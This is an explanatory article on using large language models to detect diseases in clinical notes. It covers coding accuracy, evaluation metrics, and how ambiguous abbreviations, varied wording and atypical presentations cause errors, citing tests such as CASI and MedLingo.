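# Ambiguous clinical language and atypical cases as a source of error when language models detect disease in health records

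## What does it mean for a language model to detect a disease in a health record?

Phenotyping means deciding from a patient's health record whether the patient has a given disease or feature. Hospitals, disease registries and researchers have long done this with billing codes, human readers and hand-written computer rules. In the past few years, many of them have turned to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that respond to written instructions in writing. The model receives a doctor's or nurse's note and a question, such as whether the patient has diabetes, and returns yes or no. Some of its errors occur because the notes are terse and full of shorthand, and others because the patient's illness is not typical.

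### Coded fields and free text

An electronic health record contains coded fields and free text. The coded fields hold laboratory values, prescriptions and diagnosis codes. Most diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a World Health Organization catalogue that gives each disease a short code. A clinical note is any free text that a clinician writes in the record, such as an admission note, a daily progress note or a discharge summary.

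Many researchers who want to find every patient with diabetes search for the diabetes codes. How well this works depends on how the codes were assigned. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, a study of four hospitals in Alberta, reports that trained coders read the chart of each hospital stay and enter up to 16 diagnoses. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the codes serve mainly for billing. Coding habits differ between institutions, and secondary diagnoses often go uncoded. Codes also arrive late, so the progress notes may be the main source for the diagnosis while a patient is still on the ward.

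*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that checked codes against another source, most often the patient's full chart. Across the middle half of the studies, the share of true cases that the codes caught ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%, and the share of unaffected patients correctly left without a code ranged from 90.0% to 99.6%. Patients without a disease therefore seldom receive a code for it, but in a quarter of the studies the codes missed more than half of the true cases. The number of cases found also depends on which field is searched. *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes* found that, in eight Ontario hospitals, a diabetes code in the main-diagnosis field caught 80.3% of patients with diabetes, while a code in any field caught 95.9%.

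For some purposes, diagnosis codes are more accurate than their reputation suggests. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, reviewed charts at the University of California, Los Angeles, and found that for 22 of 23 chronic conditions, at least 70% of the sampled patients with a single code for the condition had it. The exception was hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid, at 63%. Some of the wrong codes, for this and other conditions, arose because the hospital's software requires a diagnosis for every order a doctor places, and ICD has no code for a disease that is only under investigation. A doctor who orders a bone scan may therefore leave the patient coded with osteoporosis. Codes can also miss most cases of a condition. Premenstrual syndrome was coded for 0.68% of women, although its prevalence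 in pooled estimates is about 50%.

### Why use a machine to read the notes?

Human readers can recover much of the information that the codes lose, but they work slowly. The Alberta reviewers needed about an hour for each of their 4,008 charts. According to *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026), cancer registrars process hundreds of cases a year at several hours each, and the combined state data can take up to three years to reach researchers.

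Public health agencies cannot wait that long for news of an outbreak. They also need data on symptoms, which often go uncoded. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues looked for 11 respiratory symptoms, such as cough and fever, in emergency department records. They measured performance with the F1-score, which falls with both missed symptoms and false alarms. Codes scored 45.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-4, reading the notes, scored 91.4%.

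Researchers who assemble groups of patients for a study have had more mixed results. Drug-safety studies use rules based on insurance claims to find interstitial lung disease, a sometimes fatal side effect of certain cancer drugs. Stricter rules miss more patients, but Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes*, found that language models eased this trade-off. Results were less clear for eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, codes found 75% of cases in a first sample, and codes plus a language model found 91%. In a second sample, codes alone found 86%, more than the model alone.

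Clinicians also use such systems during care. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users at Duke University's hospitals completed 80,465 tasks in 11 months with Scout, a system that reads health records. Scout answers questions about one patient's record and links each claim to its source, but it does not diagnose.

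### One note, step by step

Here is an invented admission note.

> 72F, T2DM. Nausea and fatigue x2 days, denies CP. Father had MI at 60. ECG: inferior ST elevation. Troponin 850 ng/L. To cath lab, stent to RCA.

In ordinary English, the note describes a 72-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who has felt sick and tired for two days, without chest pain. Her father had a myocardial infarction (heart attack) at 60. Her electrocardiogram and her blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, point to a heart attack, and doctors have put a stent in one of her coronary arteries. A cardiologist would recognise her heart attack at once, although the only heart attack mentioned in the note is her father's.

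Suppose a researcher wants to count the patients who had a heart attack during their hospital stay. *Integrating Large Language Models with Human Expertise for Disease Detection* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied roughly the steps below to 3,088 heart patients in Alberta.

The researcher begins with a case definition, the rule for which patients count as having the disease. Here it might require a heart attack during this admission that either a clinician diagnosed or the electrocardiogram and troponin together establish. In the Ontario study, patients counted as having diabetes if they had a physician's diagnosis, a hemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.5% or more, or an earlier prescription for a diabetes drug.

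The next step is to select notes, since a long record may not fit into the model. Fuchs and colleagues kept five types of report from a window around the date of diagnosis, which cut 1,688,432 reports to 304,199. Selecting individual sentences is also possible, but it can discard relevant information. A filter that keeps only sentences with "infarction" or "MI" would reduce the invented note to its sentence about the father.

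The prompt is the written instruction given to the model with the note. A simple prompt would be "Did this patient have an acute myocardial infarction during this admission? Answer yes or no." Mukherjee and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of 29 conditions in each of 380 notes, for a total of 11,020 prompts per model.

Models tend to surround the yes or no with explanation, so the answer often has to be extracted. Mukherjee and colleagues used another language model to do this. A model may also abstain, by declining to answer or returning "uncertain", and the researcher has to decide how to count abstentions. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) describes an alternative to yes and no, in which the model rates the evidence from −3 to 3 and the researcher chooses the cut-off afterwards.

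Finally, the researcher combines the model's answers from each patient's notes into one label. Say the next day's nursing note covers only the woman's blood sugar and her lunch, and the model answers no. The simplest rule counts her as a case if the model answers yes for any note. This rule can still identify patients when some of their notes don't mention the disease, but a single wrong yes mislabels an unaffected patient. If a model wrongly answered yes for 1% of unaffected patients' notes, and the errors were independent, such a patient with 20 notes would have an 18% chance of a wrong label.

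### Finding a diagnosis and inferring one

The right answer for the woman with the stent depends on the task. If the task is to find diagnoses that a clinician has recorded, the answer is no, because nobody wrote in this note that she had a heart attack. If the task is to infer from the evidence what she had, the answer is yes. Unless a study states which of these case definitions it uses, readers cannot tell which outputs it counted as errors.

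i2b2, an American medical computing project, built this distinction into a public contest in 2008. Two obesity specialists judged discharge summaries for obesity and 15 related conditions, and they did so twice. Their "textual" judgments rested strictly on the text, with "unmentioned" as a possible label, and their "intuitive" judgments drew on what the text implied. i2b2 measured how far the two agreed with kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was lower on the implied judgments for 13 of the 16 conditions. For hypertension it fell from 0.82 to 0.67 and for acid reflux from 0.89 to 0.59, though for coronary disease it rose slightly. i2b2 had no third doctor to break ties on the implied judgments, so it released only those on which the specialists agreed. Anyone who tests a system on those labels is testing it on the easier part of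 the task.

Inference might find patients whom nobody has diagnosed. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, used five cooperating AI agents to look for early signs of cognitive decline in more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes*. But a model that infers diabetes from a metformin prescription will wrongly label some women as diabetic, because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. The Ontario definition would still count those women as cases.

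### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a model, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, a set of labels that usually comes from human reviewers or a registry and has errors of its own. Each answer then has one of four outcomes:

- true positive (TP): the model reports the disease and the reference standard lists it as present
- false positive (FP): the model reports the disease and the reference standard lists it as absent
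- false negative (FN): the model reports no disease and the reference standard lists it as present
- true negative (TN): the model reports no disease and the reference standard lists it as absent

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the standard formulas:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

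Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model classifies as disease-free. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. The F1-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A high score on one measure means little by itself. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested had a recall of 100% but a precision of 15.1%. Since 15.1% of all the note-condition pairs in their data were truly positive, the model was answering yes to practically every pair. Whether missed cases or false alarms matter more depends on the use. Saha and Edgcomb would favour recall in screening for suicide risk, where a missed patient may be in danger, and precision in less urgent screening, where false alarms wear clinicians out.

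Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of the patients studied who have the disease. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given 1,000 patients, its positive predictive value will be higher when more of them have the disease.

| | 100 patients have the disease | 10 patients have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 9 |
| False negatives | 10 | 1 |
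| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| True negatives | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 90/180 = 50% | 9/108 ≈ 8% |

The model is equally good in both columns. With 100 cases a positive answer is right half the time, and with 10 cases about one time in twelve, because there are more healthy patients to mislabel and fewer sick ones to find. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

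A model's precision on a cardiology ward is therefore a poor guide to its precision in general practice. When a label is rare, precision can be low even if specificity is very high. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model checked admission notes for 404 possible signs and symptoms. The formula above implies that an average note had about five of them. The model's specificity was 99.6%, but its precision was only 68.4%. One physician scored against another had a precision of 76.6%.

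### Four sources of ambiguity

Before language models, programs mostly matched words. *Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data* (2009) reports that the best systems for the textual task in the i2b2 contest removed noisy passages, looked up disease names in a dictionary, detected negation and applied rules. A language model takes instructions in ordinary language and needs no separate set of rules for each disease. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, GPT-4 did as well as or better than carefully built rules on notes about Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel.

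The notes themselves are as ambiguous as before. The invented note contains an example of each of four difficulties:

- Abbreviations with several meanings, or senses. "CP" is chest pain here, but in a note from a children's neurology clinic it may well be cerebral palsy.
- Varied wording. Clinicians write the same heart attack as "MI", "STEMI", "inferior infarct" or "heart attack", or record only the troponin and the stent.
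- Assertion status, which means whether a mentioned disease is present, denied, suspected, past or someone else's. The "MI" in the note belongs to the father.
- Atypical presentation, a case of a disease that lacks its usual signs or shows unusual ones. The woman had nausea and fatigue and no chest pain. A note can describe such a patient in perfectly clear language and still mislead a reader who expects the usual picture.

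## How do abbreviations lead a model to the wrong disease?

The invented admission note contains T2DM, CP, MI, ECG and RCA in fewer than thirty words, and real notes can be just as dense. Grossman Liu, Grossman and colleagues (2021) report in *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* that abbreviations make up 30–50% of the words in clinical text, compared with less than 1% in news reports. Clinicians abbreviate to save time, and colleagues in the same specialty generally understand the abbreviations. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* points out that readers from other fields often have to infer the meaning from context. A language model often has to do this too.

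### How many meanings are there?

A sense inventory is a list that pairs each abbreviation with its possible meanings. *A sense inventory for clinical abbreviations and acronyms created using clinical notes* (Moon, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2014) describes one that covers 440 of the most frequent abbreviations in 352,267 dictated notes. The researchers examined 500 random uses of each abbreviation and found 949 meanings in total, about two per abbreviation. Some meanings were specific to one kind of practice, and some uses were incorrect. The three existing reference works they checked covered only 5.7%, 8.4% and 11% of the meanings.

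Grossman Liu and colleagues later merged eight inventories into one list of 104,057 abbreviations and 170,426 meanings. Of these abbreviations, 23% have more than one meaning and 7% have at least four. "PA" has 142, including pancreatic adenocarcinoma, psoriatic arthritis, physician assistant and Pennsylvania. When the researchers checked the list against intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital, it contained the intended meaning for 91% of the ambiguous uses they sampled. Even with a complete list, a reader would still have to work out which meaning applies in a given note. The list also doesn't cover misspellings, such as "LEVF" for "LVEF", a measure of how well the heart pumps.

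An ambiguous abbreviation usually has one dominant meaning. Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, labelled the abbreviations in 1,102 discharge summaries and classed 22.6% of them as ambiguous. "PR" occurred 340 times. It meant pulse rate 314 times, "per rectal" 20 times and pulmonary regurgitation, a leaking heart valve, 6 times. A program that always answered "pulse rate" would be right 92% of the time but would miss all 6 mentions of the leaking valve. A model can therefore be highly accurate on abbreviations overall and still miss a disease completely.

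### One abbreviation, several meanings

In most notes, "SBP" means systolic blood pressure, the upper of the two blood pressure numbers. In liver medicine, it can also mean spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection of the fluid (ascites) that collects in the abdomen of people with cirrhosis. Suppose a researcher uses a model to look for the infection and gives it this invented note.

> 61M, cirrhosis, ascites. SBP 88 on arrival, improved w/ fluids.

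The number shows that "SBP" means systolic blood pressure here. If the model reads it as spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, it produces a false positive, and the patient's cirrhosis and ascites make that mistake more likely. With a second note, the model could make the opposite mistake and read peritonitis as blood pressure.

> 61M, cirrhosis. Admitted w/ SBP, day 3 of ceftriaxone.

Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic, so this patient almost certainly has the infection, spontaneous bacterial peritonitis (SBP). A model that interprets "SBP" as systolic blood pressure and labels the patient as not having the infection produces a false negative.

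Some real notes are harder to interpret than either of these. *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026) collects abbreviations from hospital records. One example describes a patient "sent to ED for SBP" who had also had "EVB", probably bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet. Such bleeding is a complication of liver disease, so "SBP" could plausibly mean spontaneous bacterial peritonitis. But bleeding also lowers blood pressure, so it could mean systolic blood pressure. A clinician with the whole chart could tell which was meant, but a model that receives only that line has to guess.

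When both meanings of an abbreviation are diseases, one misreading can cause two errors. If a model reads "CP" as cerebral palsy in a child with a cleft palate, it adds a false positive to a count of cerebral palsy and a false negative to a count of cleft palate. Other abbreviations stand for a disease in one clinic and something ordinary in another, as in this invented note about a healthy woman with an irritated eye.

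> 34F, seen in UC for red eye. SLE: no abrasion.

A patient went to urgent care ("UC") and had a slit lamp exam ("SLE"), in which a doctor looks at the eye through a microscope. But "UC" can also mean ulcerative colitis, and "SLE" can also mean systemic lupus erythematosus. Both diseases can inflame the eye, so the two wrong meanings are plausible together.

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, asked GPT-4o to mark every disease name in a set of research abstracts. Ambiguous abbreviations made up 50.9% of the terms behind its errors. One was "DM", which can mean diabetes mellitus or myotonic dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease. The figure doesn't apply directly to clinical notes. Research abstracts usually spell out an abbreviation at first use, which should make them easier, but some of the errors were disputes about labelling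 rules, such as whether "APC" names a disease or the gene that causes it.

### Several abbreviations for one disease

Clinicians may write type 2 diabetes as "T2DM", "DM2" or "NIDDM", the last from an older name for the disease. High blood lipids may appear as "HLD", for hyperlipidemia, or "DLP", for the slightly broader dyslipidemia. Here the usual error is a false negative. Consider a typical line of past medical history:

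> PMH: HTN, HLD, DM2, GERD.

A model that cannot connect "HLD" with hyperlipidemia will probably answer that the patient doesn't have it. The other conditions on the line (high blood pressure, diabetes and acid reflux) are separate diagnoses, so they don't help the model interpret the abbreviation. Harshe and colleagues list herniated lumbar disc and hepatolenticular degeneration, a rare disorder of copper metabolism, as other meanings of "HLD", so a model that guesses wrong could also produce a false positive for one of them.

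Misread abbreviations can also distort comparisons between hospitals. If doctors at one hospital write "HLD" and doctors at another write "hyperlipidemia", a model that recognizes only the full word will find more cases at the second hospital. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the condition is more common there.

### Shorthand known only to one hospital or specialty

Hospitals sometimes publish lists of approved abbreviations, and the lists disagree. Harshe and colleagues found "AA" approved as Alcoholics Anonymous at a hospital in Florida and as acute appendectomy at one in Idaho. An Idaho surgeon might write:

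> 45M, AA 2019, otherwise healthy.

A model that reads "AA" as Alcoholics Anonymous may report an alcohol problem in a man who has only had his appendix out. Some shorthand makes sense only to the team that wrote it. Harshe and colleagues, for example, could not determine what "AVCOOBTC" or "WOALS" meant. If such a string is the only trace of a diagnosis, the model will probably miss the disease.

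Recent models still have trouble with local shorthand. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) tested models on removing identifying details from notes, which is a different task from disease detection but requires the same kind of local knowledge. In one note the patient "was seen at TCH Main Campus Hematology Center", where "TCH" is the name of the institution. Most models treated it as a clinical abbreviation and left it in, despite the words that followed. When the researchers added local information to the prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 48 of 61 such institutional details that had previously been missed.

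### Why does a model pick the wrong meaning?

One reason models misread abbreviations is that notes give little context. "Admitted w/ SBP" is only three words long, and a problem list may contain only abbreviations. Filtering a record by sentence can remove even more context. In the second SBP note, a filter that dropped the mention of ceftriaxone would remove the best clue to the abbreviation's meaning.

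Another reason is the pull of the common meaning. A language model learns from its training text which words tend to occur together, and meanings that are frequent there start with an advantage. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the effect:

odds of meaning A over B, given the context = (odds of A over B in general) × (probability of the context if A is meant ÷ probability of the context if B is meant)

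In the Malaysian summaries, the odds that "PR" meant pulse rate rather than pulmonary regurgitation, before considering context, were 314 to 6, or about 52 to 1. Suppose the surrounding words are 20 times as likely when the writer means pulmonary regurgitation as when the writer means pulse rate. The odds still favour pulse rate by 52 ÷ 20, or about 2.6 to 1. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why a rare meaning needs strong context. It also shows how a model can be wrong on a specialist ward, since the model's starting odds come mostly from the web. A liver ward, for example, uses "SBP" for peritonitis far more often than the web does.

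The abbreviation's clinical meaning may also be rare or absent in the model's training data. Privacy rules keep most hospital notes off the web, so general-purpose models learn medical shorthand mainly from research papers, health sites and forums, which contain much less of it than hospital notes do.

### The MedLingo and CASI tests

A model can learn a great deal of shorthand from web text. Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022), in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, trained a model at Google on public web pages solely to replace abbreviations with their meanings. It was 92.1–97.1% accurate on several sets of notes, and in a comparison with board-certified physicians it scored 97.6% and they scored 88.7%. In 2024, Kugic and colleagues tested general chat models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on abbreviations in English, German and Portuguese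 notes.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked in *Diagnosing our datasets* where general models learn clinical shorthand and which parts they fail to learn. In both of their tests, the model had to produce the meaning itself.

The first test used the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), a public collection from Moon and colleagues' project. It contains 500 snippets from notes for each of 75 ambiguous abbreviations. Jia and colleagues started from a cleaned version and kept at most 50 snippets per meaning so that common meanings would not dominate. This left 5,887 snippets covering 59 abbreviations and 147 meanings.

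CASI's snippets sometimes contain the answer. For example, a note may mention an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later call it an "EC fistula". Jia and colleagues therefore built a second test, MedLingo. They looked for strings that resembled abbreviations in 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and picked 100 that ranged from common to rare. They wrote one short question for each with help from OpenAI's o1 model, then edited the questions by hand to remove excess context. Each prompt began with a solved example in which "creat" stands for "creatine", though a clinician would nearly always mean creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys.

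Other language models graded the answers, so that a correct meaning would count even if it was worded slightly differently. On a sample of 50 CASI answers, the grader and two human readers agreed 98% of the time. Three models graded MedLingo, and the researchers settled the 4.6% of answers on which the models disagreed. The results include four versions of Meta's LLaMA that differ in size. Size is measured in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

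| Model | CASI | MedLingo |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 44% | 54% |
| LLaMA 13B | 53% | 55% |
| LLaMA 33B | 58% | 66% |
| LLaMA 65B | 64% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not tested | 96% |

The four original LLaMA models were trained on the same text, so differences in their scores mostly reflect size. The newer Llama 3.1 8B matched the old 65B model on CASI with about an eighth of the parameters. Jia and colleagues left Claude out of the CASI test because its training data might have included the answers. On MedLingo, Claude answered 96 of 100 questions correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the three graders.

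The researchers then estimated how many documents in three large collections of training text use each abbreviation in its clinical meaning. A page that contains both "CA" and "cancer" may use "CA" to mean California, so they had GPT-4o check up to 500 documents per term and scaled the raw counts accordingly. The table compares one of the collections, Dolma, with the hospital notes.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Uses in MIMIC-IV discharge notes |
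|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test, a check of coordination | 1 | 6,457 |
| MMM | moist mucous membranes | 1 | 168,801 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| HLD | hyperlipidemia | 1,393 | 74,585 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 204,479 | 1,824 |

For "AVSS" and "HKS", the estimate in the other two collections was zero. Across all the MedLingo terms, the rank correlation between frequency in Dolma and frequency in the notes was only 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But accuracy on CASI did correlate with web frequency, at 0.56–0.72 depending on the model and the collection. Every model except Claude failed the question on "AVSS".

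How often a meaning appears on the web doesn't explain every error, and the exceptions support the idea that a common meaning can interfere with a less common one. OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, did poorly on "SBP" as spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, although the abbreviation and that meaning occur together fairly often in its training text. This is probably because "SBP" much more commonly refers to blood pressure. Larger models usually did better on such cases, but not always. LLaMA 7B and 13B never recognised "AMA" as advanced maternal age, while the 33B model did so 77% of the time and the 65B model 94%. On "DT" as the diphtheria-tetanus vaccine, accuracy rose from 2% to 36% and then fell to 18% in the largest model.

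Extra training on medical text gave mixed results. MeLLaMA 13B scored 84% on MedLingo, while the Llama 2 model it was built on scored 61%. But MeLLaMA's extra training included MIMIC-IV notes, the source of the MedLingo terms. Medical models built on Llama 3 did no better than Llama 3 itself.

All 100 MedLingo terms come from one hospital, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models understand shorthand used elsewhere. The Claude model also dates from 2024, but its result shows that a general model could already learn most of this shorthand, including "AVSS", and that the small open models' low scores did not reflect a limit of language models in general.

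### Why multiple-choice tests flatter models

In many abbreviation tests, the model chooses from a list of meanings. Jia and colleagues note that a model can score well by picking the most common meaning, or by knowing which section of the note the abbreviation came from. In the cleaned CASI data, for example, "PT" means physical therapy 452 times, prothrombin time (a clotting test) 22 times, posterior tibial 21 times and prothrombin once, so always choosing physical therapy gives 91% accuracy. After Jia and colleagues capped each meaning at 50 snippets and dropped the rarest, the same strategy gives 54%.

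The list of options also contains the answer. A model that was never trained on "AVSS" could match the letters to "afebrile, vital signs stable" if that phrase were among them. Hospital notes don't come with such a list, and a model detecting disease must also work out which abbreviation matters.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, made a harder multiple-choice test. They took medical terms from health records and offered five definitions of each, with wrong ones that closely resembled the right one. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also asked it whether a term was specialised jargon in its context, which it must judge to notice that "tears" in a note may mean torn muscle. It scored 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The second result is partly subjective, because the researchers defined jargon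 as language that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

A version of the same model with extra medical training scored 74.1% and 53.1%. The gap on definitions is within the margin of error, but the medical version was more overconfident and tended to label ordinary words in clinical text as jargon. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a "medical" model interprets shorthand better.

### Small models on the hospital's own computers

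Many hospitals do not want to send notes to an outside company, so Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *PLACID*, tested models of 2 to 10 billion parameters that ran entirely on one Apple computer. They first asked general-purpose models to find the abbreviation in a sentence and expand it. The best model at finding abbreviations succeeded 98.8% of the time, but the best expansion score was only about 0.655. When a general model found the abbreviation and a medically trained one expanded it, expansion accuracy rose to about 0.81.

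That figure describes easier conditions than a hospital would face:

- The sentences came from abstracts of published research, so they are edited prose and contain little of the shorthand found in notes.
- In the two-step test, the researchers assumed that the first step had worked and handed the second model the correct abbreviation.
- They scored answers by how many words they shared with the right one. On one of their measures, "mitral stenosis" would earn half marks for "mitral regurgitation", although one is a narrowed valve and the other a leaking one.
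- In only 9.7% of the sentences did the abbreviation have something other than its most common meaning in the collection. A simple table of the most common meanings would therefore have been right about 90% of the time.

The models did not have such a table, so 0.81 is still a respectable result for programs this small. They can expand many abbreviations in medical prose while the text stays on site, but the result doesn't show that they can tell peritonitis from blood pressure in a progress note. Medical training may also help less on notes, since the medical models had learned from research abstracts similar to the test sentences.

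Aithal and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own confidence. Some reported 98% confidence in expansions that were completely wrong. A researcher who sends only low-confidence answers to a human for review would miss these misread abbreviations.

### What happens when people misread them

Clinicians often misread abbreviations. Harshe and colleagues cite a study in which orthopedic surgeons correctly interpreted only 57% of the abbreviations in orthopedic notes. In another, first-year doctors correctly interpreted 57% of a list of abbreviations from surgical notes, nurses 30% and dietitians 21%. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a Sydney study in which up to 47% of general practitioners misread common abbreviations in hospital letters.

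Some of these mistakes reach patients. Abbreviations caused 29,974 of the medication errors that American hospitals and clinicians reported to one programme from 2004 to 2006, or 4.7% of the total. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues report that 9% to 12% of physicians in a Malaysian survey said they had given a wrong diagnosis or treatment because of a misread abbreviation. Aithal and colleagues describe a case in which a clinician read "CA", meant as cancer, as cardiac arrest. The patient received unnecessary resuscitation drugs, and chemotherapy was delayed. Such reports and surveys can't give a reliable rate of harm, because many misreadings go unnoticed and others have several causes.

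Language models that write or rewrite notes have made similar mistakes. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, a model changed psychotherapy into "physical therapy". It also turned "n3", the package size on an antidepressant prescription, into an instruction to take the drug three times a day.

Misread abbreviations matter for disease detection because the mistakes stay in the record. Harshe and colleagues describe a patient whom clinicians believed to have cerebral palsy for four years because somebody had misread "CP", which stood for cleft palate. Once a clinician or a program has written out the wrong meaning in full, later notes may repeat it, and a model that reads those notes perfectly will still report a disease the patient does not have.

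### From a misread abbreviation to a misclassified patient

Many misreadings don't change the final answer. Every model with publicly known training text failed on the same 18 MedLingo terms, and only one of these, "HLD", plainly names a disease. Most of the others are examination findings, test results or times of day. All of these models got 24 terms right, including the abbreviations for hypertension, type 2 diabetes, glioblastoma and ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. Disease names are common in research papers, which may be why models learn them better than bedside examination shorthand. A low MedLingo score therefore probably overstates how often a model would miss a disease.

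A model may report a disease the patient doesn't have if it misreads an abbreviation for evidence against that disease. For example, "NGTD" means "no growth to date", which is written when a laboratory has not grown any bacteria from a sample so far. Suppose a note reads "fever, started abx, blood cx NGTD". The patient has a fever and has started antibiotics, and the blood culture is negative so far. A model that cannot interpret "NGTD" may report a bloodstream infection.

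Misreading an abbreviation for the disease itself does little damage when the note contains other evidence of the disease. If the second SBP note also said that the abdominal fluid contained a high number of white blood cells and that the patient should take an antibiotic to prevent another infection, a model could identify peritonitis without the abbreviation. Drug lists often provide such evidence. "PD" may mean Parkinson's disease or peritoneal dialysis, but a prescription for levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's, makes the first far more likely.

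A misread abbreviation is least likely to be corrected when it appears alone in a list of past conditions, because doctors may not discuss an old or stable illness anywhere else in the note. The error can also persist when the surrounding text fits both meanings, as it did for the patient with cirrhosis and low blood pressure. Other notes may supply a missed diagnosis, but they can't undo a false positive if a single positive note is enough to classify the patient as having the disease.

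Favouring either meaning of an abbreviation leads to errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients with cirrhosis have spontaneous bacterial peritonitis (SBP), and that every record also uses "SBP" for systolic blood pressure. If a model finds 45 of the 50 cases and mistakes blood pressure for peritonitis in 2% of the other 950 patients, it produces 19 false positives, so its precision is 45/64, or about 70%. A model that always read "SBP" as blood pressure would avoid all 19, but it would miss every patient for whom the abbreviation was the only sign of the infection.

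## Why are cases missed when a note describes the disease in other words?

A clinician can avoid ambiguous abbreviations in a note and still not name the disease. The following invented example is about a man who takes pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that stimulates the immune system.

> 58-year-old man on pembrolizumab for melanoma. Blood tests show new liver inflammation. Stop pembrolizumab, start prednisone.

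Hepatitis means inflammation of the liver. If a note says only that a man has "inflammation of the liver", a program that searches for "hepatitis" will miss his case. A language model has usually learned that the two expressions mean the same thing, but OpenAI's GPT models have missed "inflammation of the liver" in real notes.

### Six kinds of variation

| Kind of wording | What the clinician writes | What the researcher is looking for |
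|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "heart attack" | myocardial infarction |
| Plain description | "both feet appear to be small" | short foot, a feature of some genetic diseases |
| Broader or narrower term | "alcoholic cirrhosis" | chronic liver disease |
| Brand name | "Glucophage" | metformin, as a clue to diabetes |
| Misspelling | "diabetis" | diabetes |
| Evidence with no name | "takes metformin, A1c 7%" | diabetes |

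Synonyms are the easiest rewordings for a keyword search to catch, because someone who knows the disease can list most of them. *PrecLLM*, a method for extracting facts from health records with small language models, can start from such a list. Its search also matches variants, such as "insulin-dependent" with or without the hyphen. It keeps each sentence that contains a match, along with the sentences before and after it. When a concept is too complex for a good list, *PrecLLM* can instead select sentences whose meaning is close to the target.

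Rules that prevent false matches can also make a program miss mentions of a disease. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) describes a program that checks whether articles about drugs mention particular diseases. It accepts only whole words and skips names shorter than four characters. The whole-word rule prevents a search for "rash" from finding "crash", but it also prevents "asthma" from matching "asthmatic". The length rule would exclude "flu".

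The same program distinguishes an exact name ("type 1 diabetes mellitus") from a synonym ("juvenile diabetes") and from a broader term ("diabetes"). It does not count the broader term as a mention of the specific disease, since "liver disease", for example, could mean cirrhosis or many other conditions. Inferring the broader category from the specific disease is safe, because everyone with alcoholic cirrhosis has a chronic liver disease. A keyword list for chronic liver disease therefore has to include every specific disease in the group.

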